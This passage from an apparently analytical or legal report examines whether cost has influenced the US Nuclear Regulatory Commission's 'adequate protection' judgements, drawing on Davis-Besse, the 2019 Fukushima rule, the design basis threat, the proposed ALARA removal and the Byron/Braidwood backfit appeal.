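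The staff valued the promise of a dedicated operator more highly, until they learned that this person would also have other duties. Meserve acknowledged the misunderstanding but said it had not affected the risk assessment. The Inspector General found no analysis from that autumn of how much the measures would reduce the risk.

In December 2001 the NRC promised FirstEnergy a written explanation, which it sent a year later. It had no list of who attended the decisive meeting or record of how they voted. GAO found nothing in the NRC's files to support or refute the claim about money, and said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. The commissioners accepted only two of the Inspector General's criticisms: that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner, and that they should have made sure the NRC and FirstEnergy understood the safety measures the same way.

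### How much proof did the NRC need?

Many staff members instead told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act against an owner without absolute proof of a violation. Davis-Besse's licence did not allow any leakage from a nozzle, and a confirmed leak would have required a shutdown within 30 hours. FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, but nobody had seen a leak.

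GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC wanted proof before it would order a shutdown but could get the proof only by shutting the plant down. If the staff needed certainty, the owner could avoid a shutdown order by choosing not to inspect the plant.

The Inspector General noted that the NRC may act whenever it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant can operate safely, and the draft order relied on that power. Collins therefore had to explain only why the NRC could no longer be confident that the nozzles were sound, not show that one was leaking. Cracks in six reactors of the same make were strong evidence for that.

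NRC officials disagreed about why the agency had not issued the order. Collins told the investigators that he had lacked a regulatory basis for it and had sent it to the commissioners only to put them on notice. Meserve replied that no senior staff member remembered Collins raising such doubts, and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date. He also denied that the NRC required absolute proof. He said the agency would have needed to establish a leak to enforce the licence's ban on leaks, but could have acted without establishing one if it lacked reasonable assurance. In its reply to GAO, NRC (2004) repeated that a weak legal case was not why it dropped the order.

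Fear of a lawsuit is not a convincing explanation either, although one official said the agency tries to be sure of winning before it acts. FirstEnergy's president had told Collins that if the staff remained unconvinced, the company would shut the plant down before the deadline without an order, and Collins confirmed this to the investigators. The agency could therefore have got the plant shut down with a telephone call to the company.

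Unresolved doubt counts against a company applying for a licence, but the NRC presumes that an operating plant is in compliance, and some of the staff behaved as though they had to disprove this. The commissioners' advisers asked why the plant would be less safe on 5 January than on 31 December, and the staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the deadline for convenience. The Inspector General thought this argument had distracted the staff from their finding that they lacked reasonable assurance without an inspection.

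GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC refused, saying its existing rules were enough in the vast majority of situations and its most senior managers would decide the unusual ones.

### Was the risk acceptable?

It is also possible that the staff honestly judged the plant safe enough for another 47 days. GAO and the NRC disagreed about whether the NRC's figures supported that judgement.

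The NRC multiplied the chance that a nozzle failure would cause a loss of cooling water, 1 in 50 a year, by the chance that such an accident would damage the fuel, about 1 in 370. The result was an extra risk of fuel damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. The staff had no guidance on shutdowns, so they used the NRC's guidance on licence changes. Under that guidance, the agency would generally reject a permanent change that raised that risk by more than 1 in 100,000 a year. GAO therefore concluded that the risk was too high.

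The NRC replied that it had never considered letting the plant run for a year without an inspection. It counted only the weeks of the extension and put the extra risk at about 1 in 200,000, which its guidance allows if further analysis supports the change. Multiplying its published figures gives a figure closer to 1 in 140,000. GAO pointed out that the NRC's guidance on temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits suggested a ceiling of 1 in 2 million. The NRC said this ceiling applied only to decisions about how long equipment could be out of service.

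The NRC's method is a sensible way to measure the total risk of a short extension, but it can make a dangerous condition look acceptable if the condition is brief enough. During the extension, the cracks roughly doubled the plant's normal risk of fuel damage, which was between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,000 a year. Internal NRC estimates of the added risk ranged from about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 7,700 a year, so uncertain that they could support either decision.

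The staff had also judged the plant against five safety principles from the same guidance, including defence in depth and adequate safety margins. On 30 November 2001, they told the commissioners' advisers that the plant probably did not meet four of them, and that one of its three barriers against a release of radiation was probably degraded. In December 2002, nine months after learning of the hole in the reactor head, the NRC finally sent FirstEnergy its explanation, which said that all three barriers had been intact and reliable.

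The staff had been asked to assess the danger from cracks, and the cracks were within the range they had predicted, so the hole does not prove that they were wrong about the cracks. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about. GAO's consultants thought the staff should have considered corrosion, since French plants had experienced it and an internal NRC memo had discussed it in 1994. The NRC answered that boric acid does not corrode a clean head, and that it had understood from FirstEnergy that the head had been cleaned. According to the NRC, FirstEnergy later paid $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice.

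The extension may have made little difference to the corrosion. The NRC's inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, in which case a December inspection would have found much the same hole. A later analysis, which the NRC learned of in 2007, suggested instead that the hole could have formed in a few weeks, but FirstEnergy had commissioned it for a dispute with its insurer.

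The staff considered FirstEnergy's costs, as several of them said, but the record does not show that they thought the plant unsafe and let it run to save the company money. More likely, the cost of a shutdown made them readier to accept weak safety measures and to demand strong evidence of danger. That would still breach the 1987 decision, which covers enforcing adequate protection as well as defining it. This is difficult to prove because the NRC failed to record its reasons.

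### The flood and earthquake requirement

The second case involved every operating plant. In 2012 the NRC ordered owners to keep emergency cooling equipment and, separately, asked them to reassess decades-old earthquake and flood estimates. Owners therefore had to start planning how to protect the equipment before they knew how large a flood or earthquake it might face.

In March 2015 the Commission approved a staff recommendation that owners take the new flood estimates into account in their plans. McCree (2016), in *Draft Final Rule*, sent the commissioners a draft that would write the 2012 requirements into the NRC's regulations and add several more. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the staff's plan for the rule had four parts beyond the original orders:

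- owners would take the reassessed flood and earthquake hazards into account in their mitigation strategies
- they would combine their various emergency procedures into one system, with suitable staffing
- they would train and qualify the people involved
- they would hold regular drills

The industry did not openly oppose the draft. In July 2017, Pollock wrote for the Nuclear Energy Institute that the industry supported issuing the rule and that the NRC had satisfactorily resolved the industry's earlier comments (*Industry Concern with the Wording of the Drill and Exercises Requirements*, 2017). Pollock's remaining concern was the staff's wording of the section on drills. Some of the NRC's own staff formally declined to endorse the draft (NRC, *Non-Concurrence Process Documentation*).

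On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved a much shorter rule, with the three Republicans, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, outvoting the two Democrats, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns. Caputo and Wright had joined the Commission after the staff submitted the draft. The final version kept the requirements for cooling equipment and fuel pool instruments, but not the requirement to protect the equipment against the reassessed hazards. It also left the detailed provisions on drills, staffing and combined procedures to guidance.

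The change cut the rule's estimated cost from $1.7 million per site to about $110,000, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication. In a draft of the rule, the NRC had attributed most of the cost to work on the reassessed hazards.

### The majority's reasons

*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook 2019), the Commission's decision memo, explains the vote in the order that the backfit rule requires. The commissioners first asked whether requirements for training, drills, staffing and combined procedures were necessary for adequate protection. They decided that the 2012 orders were enough and that no new information had changed this. They then found that the compliance exception did not apply. Finally, they asked whether the requirements would substantially increase safety at a justified cost. They found no basis for expecting a substantial increase, so they did not have to compare costs with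 benefits.

Morgan Lewis described the majority as rejecting the hazard requirement for the same reason, but the memo treats that requirement separately. It does not find that protection against the reassessed hazards was unnecessary for adequate protection or would bring too little benefit. The commissioners wrote only that the NRC would keep examining those hazards plant by plant and decide in each case whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reported that the NRC had told 33 plants to carry out seismic risk assessments.

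The majority also objected to how the requirement had originated. The staff had relied on the Commission's 2015 decision, which was an instruction to them, and Svinicki, Caputo and Wright argued that the NRC should not use such instructions to impose obligations on owners. That is a fair point about procedure, but a rulemaking with public comment is the normal way to turn a policy into an obligation, and the staff had just completed one.

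### The case against plant-by-plant decisions

Baran and Burns filed separate statements, listed in NRC's *SRM-M190124A* (2019). Burns wrote that the majority had effectively dismissed the 2015 decision and would "significantly weaken" the agency's most lasting response to Fukushima. Baran also objected to the loss of the provisions on training, drills and staffing. In a May 2019 letter to Senator Thomas Carper (NRC, 2019), a dissenting commissioner argued that the plant-by-plant work was never meant to replace the rule.

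The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) made the most direct criticism. The group wanted owners to protect their plants against "the real-world hazards they face today", not the hazards engineers estimated with obsolete methods when the plants were built.

Suppose, for example, that a plant's designers expected a flood no higher than three metres, and the owner keeps an emergency pump in a building that stays dry up to that level. A new study then predicts a four-metre flood. A flood that high could disable the plant's normal cooling, and it would also submerge the pump that the operators would then need.

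Under the staff's draft, the owner would have had to protect the pump against the new flood level or find another way to keep the fuel cool. Under the final rule, the owner may leave the pump where it is unless the NRC orders a change at that plant. To order one, the NRC would have to show that the change was necessary for adequate protection or would pass the cost test.

The majority's approach suits hazards that differ greatly between sites. A plant on high ground may need no changes, and the NRC can set priorities according to the danger at each plant. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* quoted the agency's assurance that the work would continue outside the rule. But a series of individual decisions is harder for the public to follow, and in each one the NRC has to justify acting, as it did at Davis-Besse.

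The practical effect may have been modest. Carper and another Democratic senator, Sheldon Whitehouse, wrote that most of the industry had already dealt with the issues, but they found it "very concerning" that the NRC would not make continuing action mandatory. Exchange Monitor reported that Whitehouse asked the commissioners at a hearing whether companies had used "some kind of industry back door" to influence them after the comment period closed. Svinicki promised to reply later. Whitehouse's question is not evidence that any such contact took place.

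### Why did the majority remove it?

The fall in the estimated cost is the main evidence that the majority wanted to spare the owners. At $1.7 million for each of about 65 sites, the total was about $110 million, and the commissioners saved the industry most of it by dropping the hazard requirement. They did not cite this saving as a reason. The full amount was less than 3 percent of the $4 billion the industry said it had already spent on protection against extreme events, and the industry's trade association had supported the more expensive draft. The commissioners may have been influenced by a wish to save the owners money, but the evidence is much weaker than at Davis-Besse, where officials said they had considered the owner's costs.

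Some plants were still analysing the new hazards, and the majority could have argued that this left the evidence too uncertain for a general rule. But the commissioners acknowledged in the same memo that much of the reassessment was complete, so they could have required protection wherever a finished study showed a greater hazard and left the other plants until their studies were done.

For training, drills and staffing, the record best supports the view that the commissioners honestly disagreed about where adequate protection ends. The majority considered that question first, answered it without referring to cost, and then applied the rest of the backfit rule in order. Morgan Lewis saw the vote as part of a wider NRC effort to apply that rule more rigorously. The split along party lines suggests that the commissioners' general views on regulation affected what they counted as adequate protection,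 as one would expect when the term has no numerical definition.

Owners had produced new estimates of the flood and earthquake hazards at their sites, and the commissioners had to decide whether equipment that could survive only the hazards in the old estimates still gave adequate protection. The majority left that decision to the staff, who would have to make it separately for each plant.

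## Does cost influence the label anyway?

Knowing what a measure costs can influence officials' judgement of whether it is necessary, as it probably did at Davis-Besse. Cost can also matter because the wording of the rules allows the NRC to choose the cheaper of two ways to make a plant safe, or to ask only what it can "reasonably" expect of an owner.

### Choosing the cheaper way

Paragraph (a)(7) of the backfit rule applies when there is more than one way to reach adequate protection. Ordinarily the owner chooses, and will often choose the cheapest way. If the NRC needs to prescribe a particular way, it may consider cost, as long as the plant is still adequately protected. This is consistent with the 1987 ban on weighing cost, because if two measures make a plant equally safe, the more expensive one adds no protection.

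It can be hard to tell, though, whether two measures reach the same level of protection. Suppose the staff decide that the imaginary reactor's risk of two severe accidents in 100,000 years is too high for adequate protection, and that one in 100,000 would be acceptable. The new $30 million pump would achieve that. The owner instead offers to connect the plant's existing fire pumps to the cooling system for $4 million, which would reduce the risk to an estimated 1.2 in 100,000.

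The fire pumps would leave the risk 20 percent above the staff's target. But the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, so an engineer could honestly say that the two options are indistinguishable. If the staff accept the fire pumps for that reason, they will record the decision as a choice between two ways of meeting the same target, although they will have allowed 1.2 times the target risk. The next owner could then cite this precedent and ask for 1.4 times. If both options had cost $30 million, the staff would have had little reason to overlook the difference.

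An outsider could at least spot the change in this example, because the staff started with a figure. In practice, the NRC would probably describe its aim in words, such as reliable cooling after a loss of power, and both options might fit that description. One partial safeguard is to settle the aim in writing before anyone compares prices. The NRC did not do this in 2003, when it revised its account of the attacks a nuclear plant must be able to defeat.

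### The design basis threat

The NRC calls that account the design basis threat. It covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, and the size of any vehicle bomb. The public regulation describes the threat in general terms, and secret documents contain the details.

The NRC issued its first design basis threat in 1977. It added a vehicle bomb in 1994, after the truck bombing of the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a nuclear plant. It called that change a "matter of prudence" that went beyond adequate protection, and it carried out a cost-benefit analysis. In April 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, it ordered plants to defend against a tougher threat, and in 2007 it wrote the threat's general features into its regulations. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) says the 2007 rule redefined the level of security necessary for adequate protection. Defense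 against a larger vehicle bomb was now part of adequate protection, although the NRC had treated defense against the first one as an improvement beyond it.

The NRC limits the design basis threat to the largest force against which private guards "can reasonably be expected to defend", even though it can imagine worse attacks. Guards cannot lawfully use some military weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles. In 1967, amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, the NRC's predecessor adopted a regulation that also excuses owners from defending against enemies of the United States. The NRC expects the armed forces, the police and other agencies to deal with anything larger than the design basis threat.

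### What the industry said in 2003

GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes how the NRC arrived at the tougher threat. In January 2003 the NRC's threat analysts, who study intelligence about terrorist groups, sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. The NRC asked the industry what a private force could reasonably defend against and how much the defences would cost. The analysts were still working through the intelligence when the answers arrived. NRC officials told GAO that they had combined the analysis and the consultation to save time.

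The Nuclear Energy Institute replied that defending against one of the weapons in the draft would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first, and up to $2 million a year after that. For the 65 sites then operating, the total would be $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. The institute also objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, partly because some sites did not have enough land to keep a vehicle far enough away. The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped several of the weapons it had objected to.

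The analysts explained that terrorists had rarely used such large bombs or those weapons. NRC officials told GAO that the draft had changed because of further analysis, not the industry's objections. What the analysts kept gives this some support. They kept the threat of a violent insider, although the institute had estimated that defending against one would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, plus $5 million a year for extra staff. They also kept one weapon over the institute's opposition because terrorists had used it around the world for decades.

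The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other, without giving a reason in the document recording their decision. In their individual votes, one commissioner associated the weapons with an enemy of the United States, and another wanted the staff to assess whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. The Commission also asked for a study of one of the weapons, including the cost of defending against it. A commissioner who had wanted to keep both weapons told GAO that defending against one of them was affordable. That argument favoured more protection but still relied on cost, and someone who reasons this way might well leave out a weapon if the defence were too expensive.

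GAO found that the process had made the NRC's design basis threat appear to be based on what the industry thought reasonable and feasible rather than on what terrorists could do. It did not conclude that cost had decided the threat. The US Department of Energy consulted with the NRC, and its own design basis threat for comparable sites included several weapons that the NRC left out.

GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, to insulate the analysts from them. It also wanted the commissioners to define "reasonable" in writing, including which factors counted and how much. NRC officials said they had already changed the process to keep the analysis of intelligence separate. But they resisted detailed criteria, which they said would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

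### Public Citizen's argument

When the NRC proposed to write the new threat into its regulations, the California group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace objected that the limit on what private guards could reasonably do implied a cost test. The NRC replied that it had not used cost to define the threat and agreed that the law would forbid doing so. But it added that the relative cost of different methods might affect "specific aspects of implementation", which it sets out in guidance and in the secret documents on the attackers.

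This looks like the same allowance as paragraph (a)(7), since it lets the NRC consider cost when choosing a method. But the secret documents also specify the attackers' weapons and ammunition. A reader without a security clearance cannot tell whether cost has influenced only how a plant defends itself, or also what it must defend against.

The commissioners' votes in NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007) do not settle whether cost influences the label. Jaczko, then a commissioner, wrote that the limit on private guards was "not related to financial constraints". He placed it at the point where owners would need private armies with military capabilities. But he also noted that the NRC had no public criteria for deciding what to include in the DBT, and that Mothers for Peace had inferred from this that cost was a factor.

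An advocacy group asked the NRC to require "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would stop an aircraft before it hit a reactor building. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan wrote that they would provide almost no additional protection "at exorbitant cost". He also thought that plants were already adequately protected, in which case he was free to consider cost. But he made both points in the same passage, and a reader cannot tell whether he would have found existing protection adequate if the shields had been cheap.

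Several commenters wanted the rule to cover an attacking force of at least 19, the number of hijackers in 2001, but the NRC declined. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued together with Mothers for Peace, and New York State brought its own challenge. In *Brief for Petitioners Public Citizen, Inc*, Public Citizen's lawyers, Nelson and Rosenbaum (2007), pointed out that the law restricts the weapons guards may carry but not how many guards an owner may hire. McGaffigan had put the average at 125 guards per site, or about 25 on each shift. The lawyers argued that if the NRC thought it unreasonable to expect a plant to employ enough guards to resist a larger attack, it was hard to imagine any reason except the expense.

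Nelson and Rosenbaum also made an argument that would hold even if cost had played no part. The NRC had reasoned that a plant was adequately protected if it could defeat the largest force that private guards could reasonably be expected to face. Nelson and Rosenbaum called this a non sequitur, because the guards' abilities do not determine the size of an attack. If terrorists could plausibly send a larger force, somebody else would have to stop it, and the NRC had given no assurance that anyone would. It had said only that other agencies shared the responsibility and that guards would keep fighting against a stronger enemy, which the brief compared to Custer's Last Stand.

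### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009). Judge Hall, writing for the court, found that the allegation about cost had "no basis in the record". The NRC had consistently denied considering cost, and its explanations concerned practicality, feasibility and how to divide the work between private guards and the government. Hall also thought the NRC could have a reason other than cost for limiting the number of guards, since a plant might struggle to maintain facilities for a private "standing army".

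The court also relied on the NRC's finding that plants were adequately protected against an air attack by other federal agencies' efforts to prevent one and by measures at the plants to limit the damage. It reasoned that any additional defence would go beyond adequate protection, so the NRC could lawfully consider its cost.

The point about a standing army is weaker than it looks, because enough money would overcome most obstacles to housing and training more guards, although a site may run out of land or an owner may be unable to find suitable recruits. Officials who call such a measure "infeasible" often mean that it would cost more than it seems to be worth. The court's reasoning on aircraft is legally sound, but it starts from the finding that protection was already adequate, so it does not help to show whether cost had influenced that finding.

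The court, however, had to decide only whether the NRC had given a rational explanation that the record supported, not what the commissioners privately thought. The NRC had lawfully kept the size of the attacking force secret, so the challengers could not show that a larger force was likely or that the NRC had rejected one because of cost.

Judge Thomas dissented in part, on grounds other than cost. He accepted the "reasonable" limit as a way of dividing responsibility between private and public forces, but objected that the NRC had left out air attacks without a proper explanation. The agency relied on unpublished studies to conclude that a crash was unlikely to cause a harmful release of radiation. It did not mention other studies in the record, some of which it had commissioned, that indicated a risk of serious damage or even a meltdown. Nor did it explain why plants needed barriers against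 truck bombs but not against airliners. If Thomas was right, the NRC had not properly shown that existing protection was adequate, so it was not yet entitled to consider the cost of further protection.

### ALARA, a duty that weighs cost openly

The NRC's radiation rules account for cost more openly. A licensee may expose a member of the public to no more than 0.1 rem a year, and most workers to no more than 5 rem a year. Even below those limits, licensees must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The regulation's definition requires them to consider the state of technology and the cost of an improvement relative to its benefits. A hospital or reactor whose workers receive only half the permitted dose must still reduce it if it reasonably can.

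For example, suppose a metal shield would spare a plant's maintenance workers 20 person-rem. At the NRC's figure of $7,300 per person-rem, that is worth $146,000. A $50,000 shield would be reasonable, but a $500,000 one would not. Licensees do not have to do this calculation every time, but it shows the kind of judgement ALARA calls for.

ALARA depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that even the smallest dose adds some risk. If the model is right, a worker who receives less than the limit still bears some risk, and it makes sense to keep reducing the dose until the next reduction would cost more than it is worth.

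ALARA weighs cost, so using it to set the level of adequate protection would conflict with the 1987 decision. The natural reading is that the dose limits belong to adequate protection and ALARA is an improvement beyond it. The NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (July 2026) is consistent with this reading. It proposes to remove ALARA from the regulations and says that the remaining rules would maintain "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". If so, ALARA is not necessary for adequate protection, and the NRC may consider cost when deciding whether to keep it.

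### The case for and against removing it

The proposal responds to Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which licensees would have to take stricter measures as workers' doses approached the limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the Department of Energy had already stopped using ALARA.

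The NRC mainly objects that ALARA is too subjective. An inspector can always ask whether a dose could be a little lower, and the rules set no stopping point. The law firm Pillsbury quotes the agency's view that such caution can undervalue useful activities "at great economic costs or stifling of innovation". NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". He expected little change at existing plants, but thought companies building small new reactors could move faster if they knew exactly what the rules required.

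The estimated savings are modest. The NRC puts them at about $9.5 million a year for the industry, plus less than $1 million for itself and the states that regulate radioactive materials on its behalf. At the NRC's figure of $7,300 per person-rem, the harm would outweigh the industry's savings if the change raised the combined dose of everyone exposed by more than about 1,300 person-rem a year.

Doses could creep up towards the limits once licensees no longer have to keep reducing them. The NRC answered McDermott that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and pointed to its remaining standards and the industry's existing practices. The claim about health effects depends on small doses being much less harmful than the linear no-threshold model implies. But the NRC defended that model as recently as 2021, when it rejected three petitions to abandon it. It also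 used the model to derive the present limits in 1991, setting the limit for workers so that their risk of fatal cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries.

The proposal would also make the dose limits more flexible, although supporters stress that the limits will stay the same. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses stayed within a cap covering several years. The NRC could also grant variances from the public limits, case by case, if the licensee had adequate controls. If the limits now mark adequate protection, the NRC would have to justify each variance on safety grounds and could not cite the expense of compliance as a reason to grant it.

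More than 550 people joined a public meeting in August, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), and the staff could not answer all their questions. One question was about a new threshold of 25 millirem (a quarter of the annual public limit) for radioactive releases. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026) reported that a staff member replied that the threshold only determined when a licensee must report a release to the NRC, and that licensees would still have to monitor smaller releases. Several participants complained that the comment period was too short for such a large change, but the NRC refused to extend it.

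The NRC published the proposed rule on 15 July, with comments due by 31 August (National Law Review, 2026). In July it expected to finish the rule "in the coming months". The rule was still a proposal in late August, when Brumfiel reported on it for NPR (*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). It would let existing licensees keep their present programmes (Nuclear News, *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026).

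The dispute over small doses could also affect the cost test for backfits. The NRC's figure of $7,300 assumes that each person-rem carries the same risk, whether one person receives it or a thousand people share it. In a reactor accident, much of the total dose could come from small doses to many people. If the NRC decided that these did little or no harm, the imaginary reactor's pump would be worth even less than the earlier calculation showed, and fewer real improvements would pass the cost test. The NRC could then impose many of the improvements that failed only by finding them necessary for adequate protection.

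### The ADVANCE Act

Congress has also told the NRC to pay more attention to the benefits of nuclear power. Section 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law intended to speed up the deployment of new reactors, required the agency to rewrite its mission statement within a year. The new statement had to include a commitment to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

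Section 501(a) does not amend either provision that the 1987 decision relied on. It requires the NRC to stay consistent with the Atomic Energy Act's existing policies, and specifically mentions reasonable assurance of adequate protection. A measure necessary for adequate protection is not an unnecessary limit on nuclear energy, so the NRC must still require it whatever it costs. The agency also could not accept a lower level of protection in exchange for the benefit to society of cheaper electricity.

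The new mission has more influence where the NRC has a choice, for instance about how quickly to review an application or whether to require an improvement beyond adequate protection. In its radiation proposal, the NRC cites its guidance on the mission statement and describes the proposed changes as consistent with the aims of the ADVANCE Act.

The mission could also affect borderline judgements about adequate protection itself. Officials who are unsure whether a measure is necessary now have a formal instruction to avoid unnecessary limits, but they still have no figure for deciding which limits are necessary. The NRC had a similar goal at the time of Davis-Besse, and it did not keep cost out of that decision.

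## Who can overrule the NRC's choice of label?

A reactor owner who thinks the NRC has wrongly exempted a requirement from the cost test can appeal within the agency and then sue. Someone living near the plant who thinks the NRC has wrongly declined to impose a requirement can ask it to act, but courts seldom review a refusal. The President has gained more influence over both kinds of decision since 2025.

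### Appeals by owners

According to the NRC's 2020 draft guidelines, when the staff impose a backfit on a single plant, the owner can appeal first to the director of the responsible office and then to the executive director for operations, who heads the NRC staff. The owner can also appeal "forward fits", which are new conditions the staff attach to something the owner has requested, such as permission to raise a reactor's output. If the NRC issues a formal order, the owner can demand a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

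The Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a group of senior managers, reviews backfits that affect many plants, which gives owners some protection before the NRC imposes them. Under its charter, the committee helps NRC offices carry out the Commission's backfit policy. It can only advise, and in 2016 it had no mandate to review backfits at single plants. It also has nothing to review when the staff decide not to propose a requirement.

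### Byron and Braidwood

Exelon owned the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, which have two reactors each. In these reactors, a tank called the pressurizer keeps the cooling water under pressure. The tank normally has steam at the top, which its safety valves can release. If the emergency cooling pumps started by mistake, they could fill the tank and push water through the valves. NRC staff worried that a valve might then stick open, turning a minor malfunction into a loss-of-coolant accident. Exelon ruled out that kind of escalation in its own safety documents.

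The NRC approved Exelon's analysis of this event in 2001 and 2004. Its staff began to doubt the analysis in 2011, while reviewing another request to raise output. On 9 October 2015 they told Exelon that the plants did not comply with several regulations. They said they would assume that a valve would stick open unless Exelon showed that the valve was qualified to release water, and they cited the American Society of Mechanical Engineers code as the standard. The staff conceded that this was a backfit, but they relied on the compliance exception and did no backfit analysis.

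The exception is narrower than its text suggests. The Commission explained in 1985 that it covers failures to meet "known and established standards" because of "omission or mistake of fact". Exelon appealed, arguing that there had been no such mistake. William Dean, the director of the reactor office, rejected the appeal in May 2016. He found that the earlier reviewers had wrongly believed the valves were qualified for water.

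Exelon then appealed to Victor McCree, the head of the staff. In its *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016), the company replied that the earlier reviewers had known which tests the valves had passed and had accepted them. If the NRC could call that a mistake of fact, Exelon argued, the exception would "consume the backfit rule".

McCree appointed a panel, which sided with Exelon. In a draft of its report to the NRC, the panel found that the 2001 reviewers had consulted the agency's most knowledgeable expert on these valves, studied the industry's test results and judged that the valves were unlikely to stick. The established standard, both then and in 2016, allowed them to rely on such a judgement. The demand for certification under the engineering code first appeared in the backfit. The panel considered the staff's position "well-intentioned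 and conservative", but concluded that it was a new interpretation and that the compliance exception therefore did not apply.

McCree granted the appeal on 15 September 2016, although the reactor office disagreed with the panel. Morgan Lewis' *Backfit Strategy Developments* (2016) points out that he repeatedly acknowledged the staff's technical concerns but decided the case on the legal test for the exception.

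The choice of exception probably decided whether Exelon had to do anything. The NRC's research office estimated that a perfect fix would reduce the frequency of core damage by at most 1.5 in 10 million a year. Even if every such accident exposed the public to 3 million person-rem, as at the imaginary reactor, preventing that exposure would be worth only about $3,300 a year per reactor at the NRC's current rate. The fix would have had to be very cheap to pass the cost test.

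The panel noted that the reactor office could still try to justify the backfit as necessary for adequate protection or as a cost-justified improvement. Exelon could have appealed an adequate-protection label too, but that appeal would have been harder to decide. The first panel could reject the compliance exception because the Commission had spelled out what the exception covers. The Commission has never done the same for adequate protection, so a second panel would have had to decide for itself whether the plants were safe enough.

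In *Nuclear Energy Institute Comments on September 13, 2016 Public Meeting*, Pietrangelo (2016) welcomed the first panel's view that the burden of proof is on the staff, and urged the NRC to do equally rigorous evaluations whenever it uses the adequate-protection exceptions. McCree had asked the panel whether Byron and Braidwood were adequately protected as well as compliant. In its draft, the panel answered only that they complied, which was enough under the NRC's presumption that a compliant plant is adequately safe.

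### Requests from the public

Members of the public had no right to appeal against McCree's decision. Their main recourse is a petition under section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations, which lets anyone ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The petition must ask for enforcement action, and the NRC handles general safety concerns by other means. A board of NRC staff considers the petition, and the director of the responsible office makes any formal decision. The commissioners may choose to review that decision, but the regulation does not let the petitioner ask them to.

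Samuel Miranda, a former NRC official, was one of the first people to use this process after Exelon's victory. He had helped start the dispute by signing the July 2014 staff memo calling for the backfit, Jackson's *Imposition of Facility-Specific Backfit*, on behalf of his branch chief. He filed a petition about the two plants on 15 November 2016, two months after McCree's decision, and put his case to a review board by telephone the following March (transcribed in NRC's *10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Board RE Braidwood/Byron* (2017)). In May 2019, the NRC nevertheless withdrew a 2005 guidance document that the staff had cited in support of the backfit. Miranda circulated a response that October, *Samuel Miranda response to the NRC's withdrawal of RIS 2005-29* (2019).

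An owner's second appeal goes above the office that imposed the backfit, but a petition may go no higher than the office whose judgement the petitioner disputes. The NRC closed another of Miranda's petitions, from September 2017, after managers in the reactor office agreed to the board's recommendation (Donoghue, *Closure Letter for Samuel Miranda*). The NRC does publish formal decisions on some petitions, including one that Barry Quigley filed in February 2017 asking it to cite Exelon for violations at the same plants (NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*).

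The public has stronger rights when an owner applies for a licence or a change to one, because people whose interests are affected can request a hearing, though they generally cannot use it to challenge the NRC's regulations. They have little access to hearings on enforcement orders. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the attorney general of Massachusetts wanted to argue that an order to the Pilgrim nuclear plant did not go far enough. The D.C. Circuit held that the NRC could limit the hearing to whether the order was justified. This means a neighbour cannot get a hearing to argue for a stronger order, although an owner can get one to argue that the order is unnecessary. The court pointed to section 2.206 as the alternative.

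### Refusals to enforce

At that time, a court might still review the NRC's refusal of a petition. In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others had asked the Atomic Energy Commission to shut down several reactors because their emergency cooling might not work. The Commission replied that the law required reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and that reactors meeting its interim cooling criteria provided it.

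The D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal in *Nader v. NRC*, but only after considering the Commission's reasons. Robinson (1975), writing for the court, found that the record supported the Commission's conclusion that the reactors were safe enough. He also thought that regulators could not improve their standards if every criticism of the existing ones forced them to close plants. The petitioners had not challenged the cooling criteria when the Commission adopted them, and Robinson refused to let them do so indirectly by requesting a shutdown.

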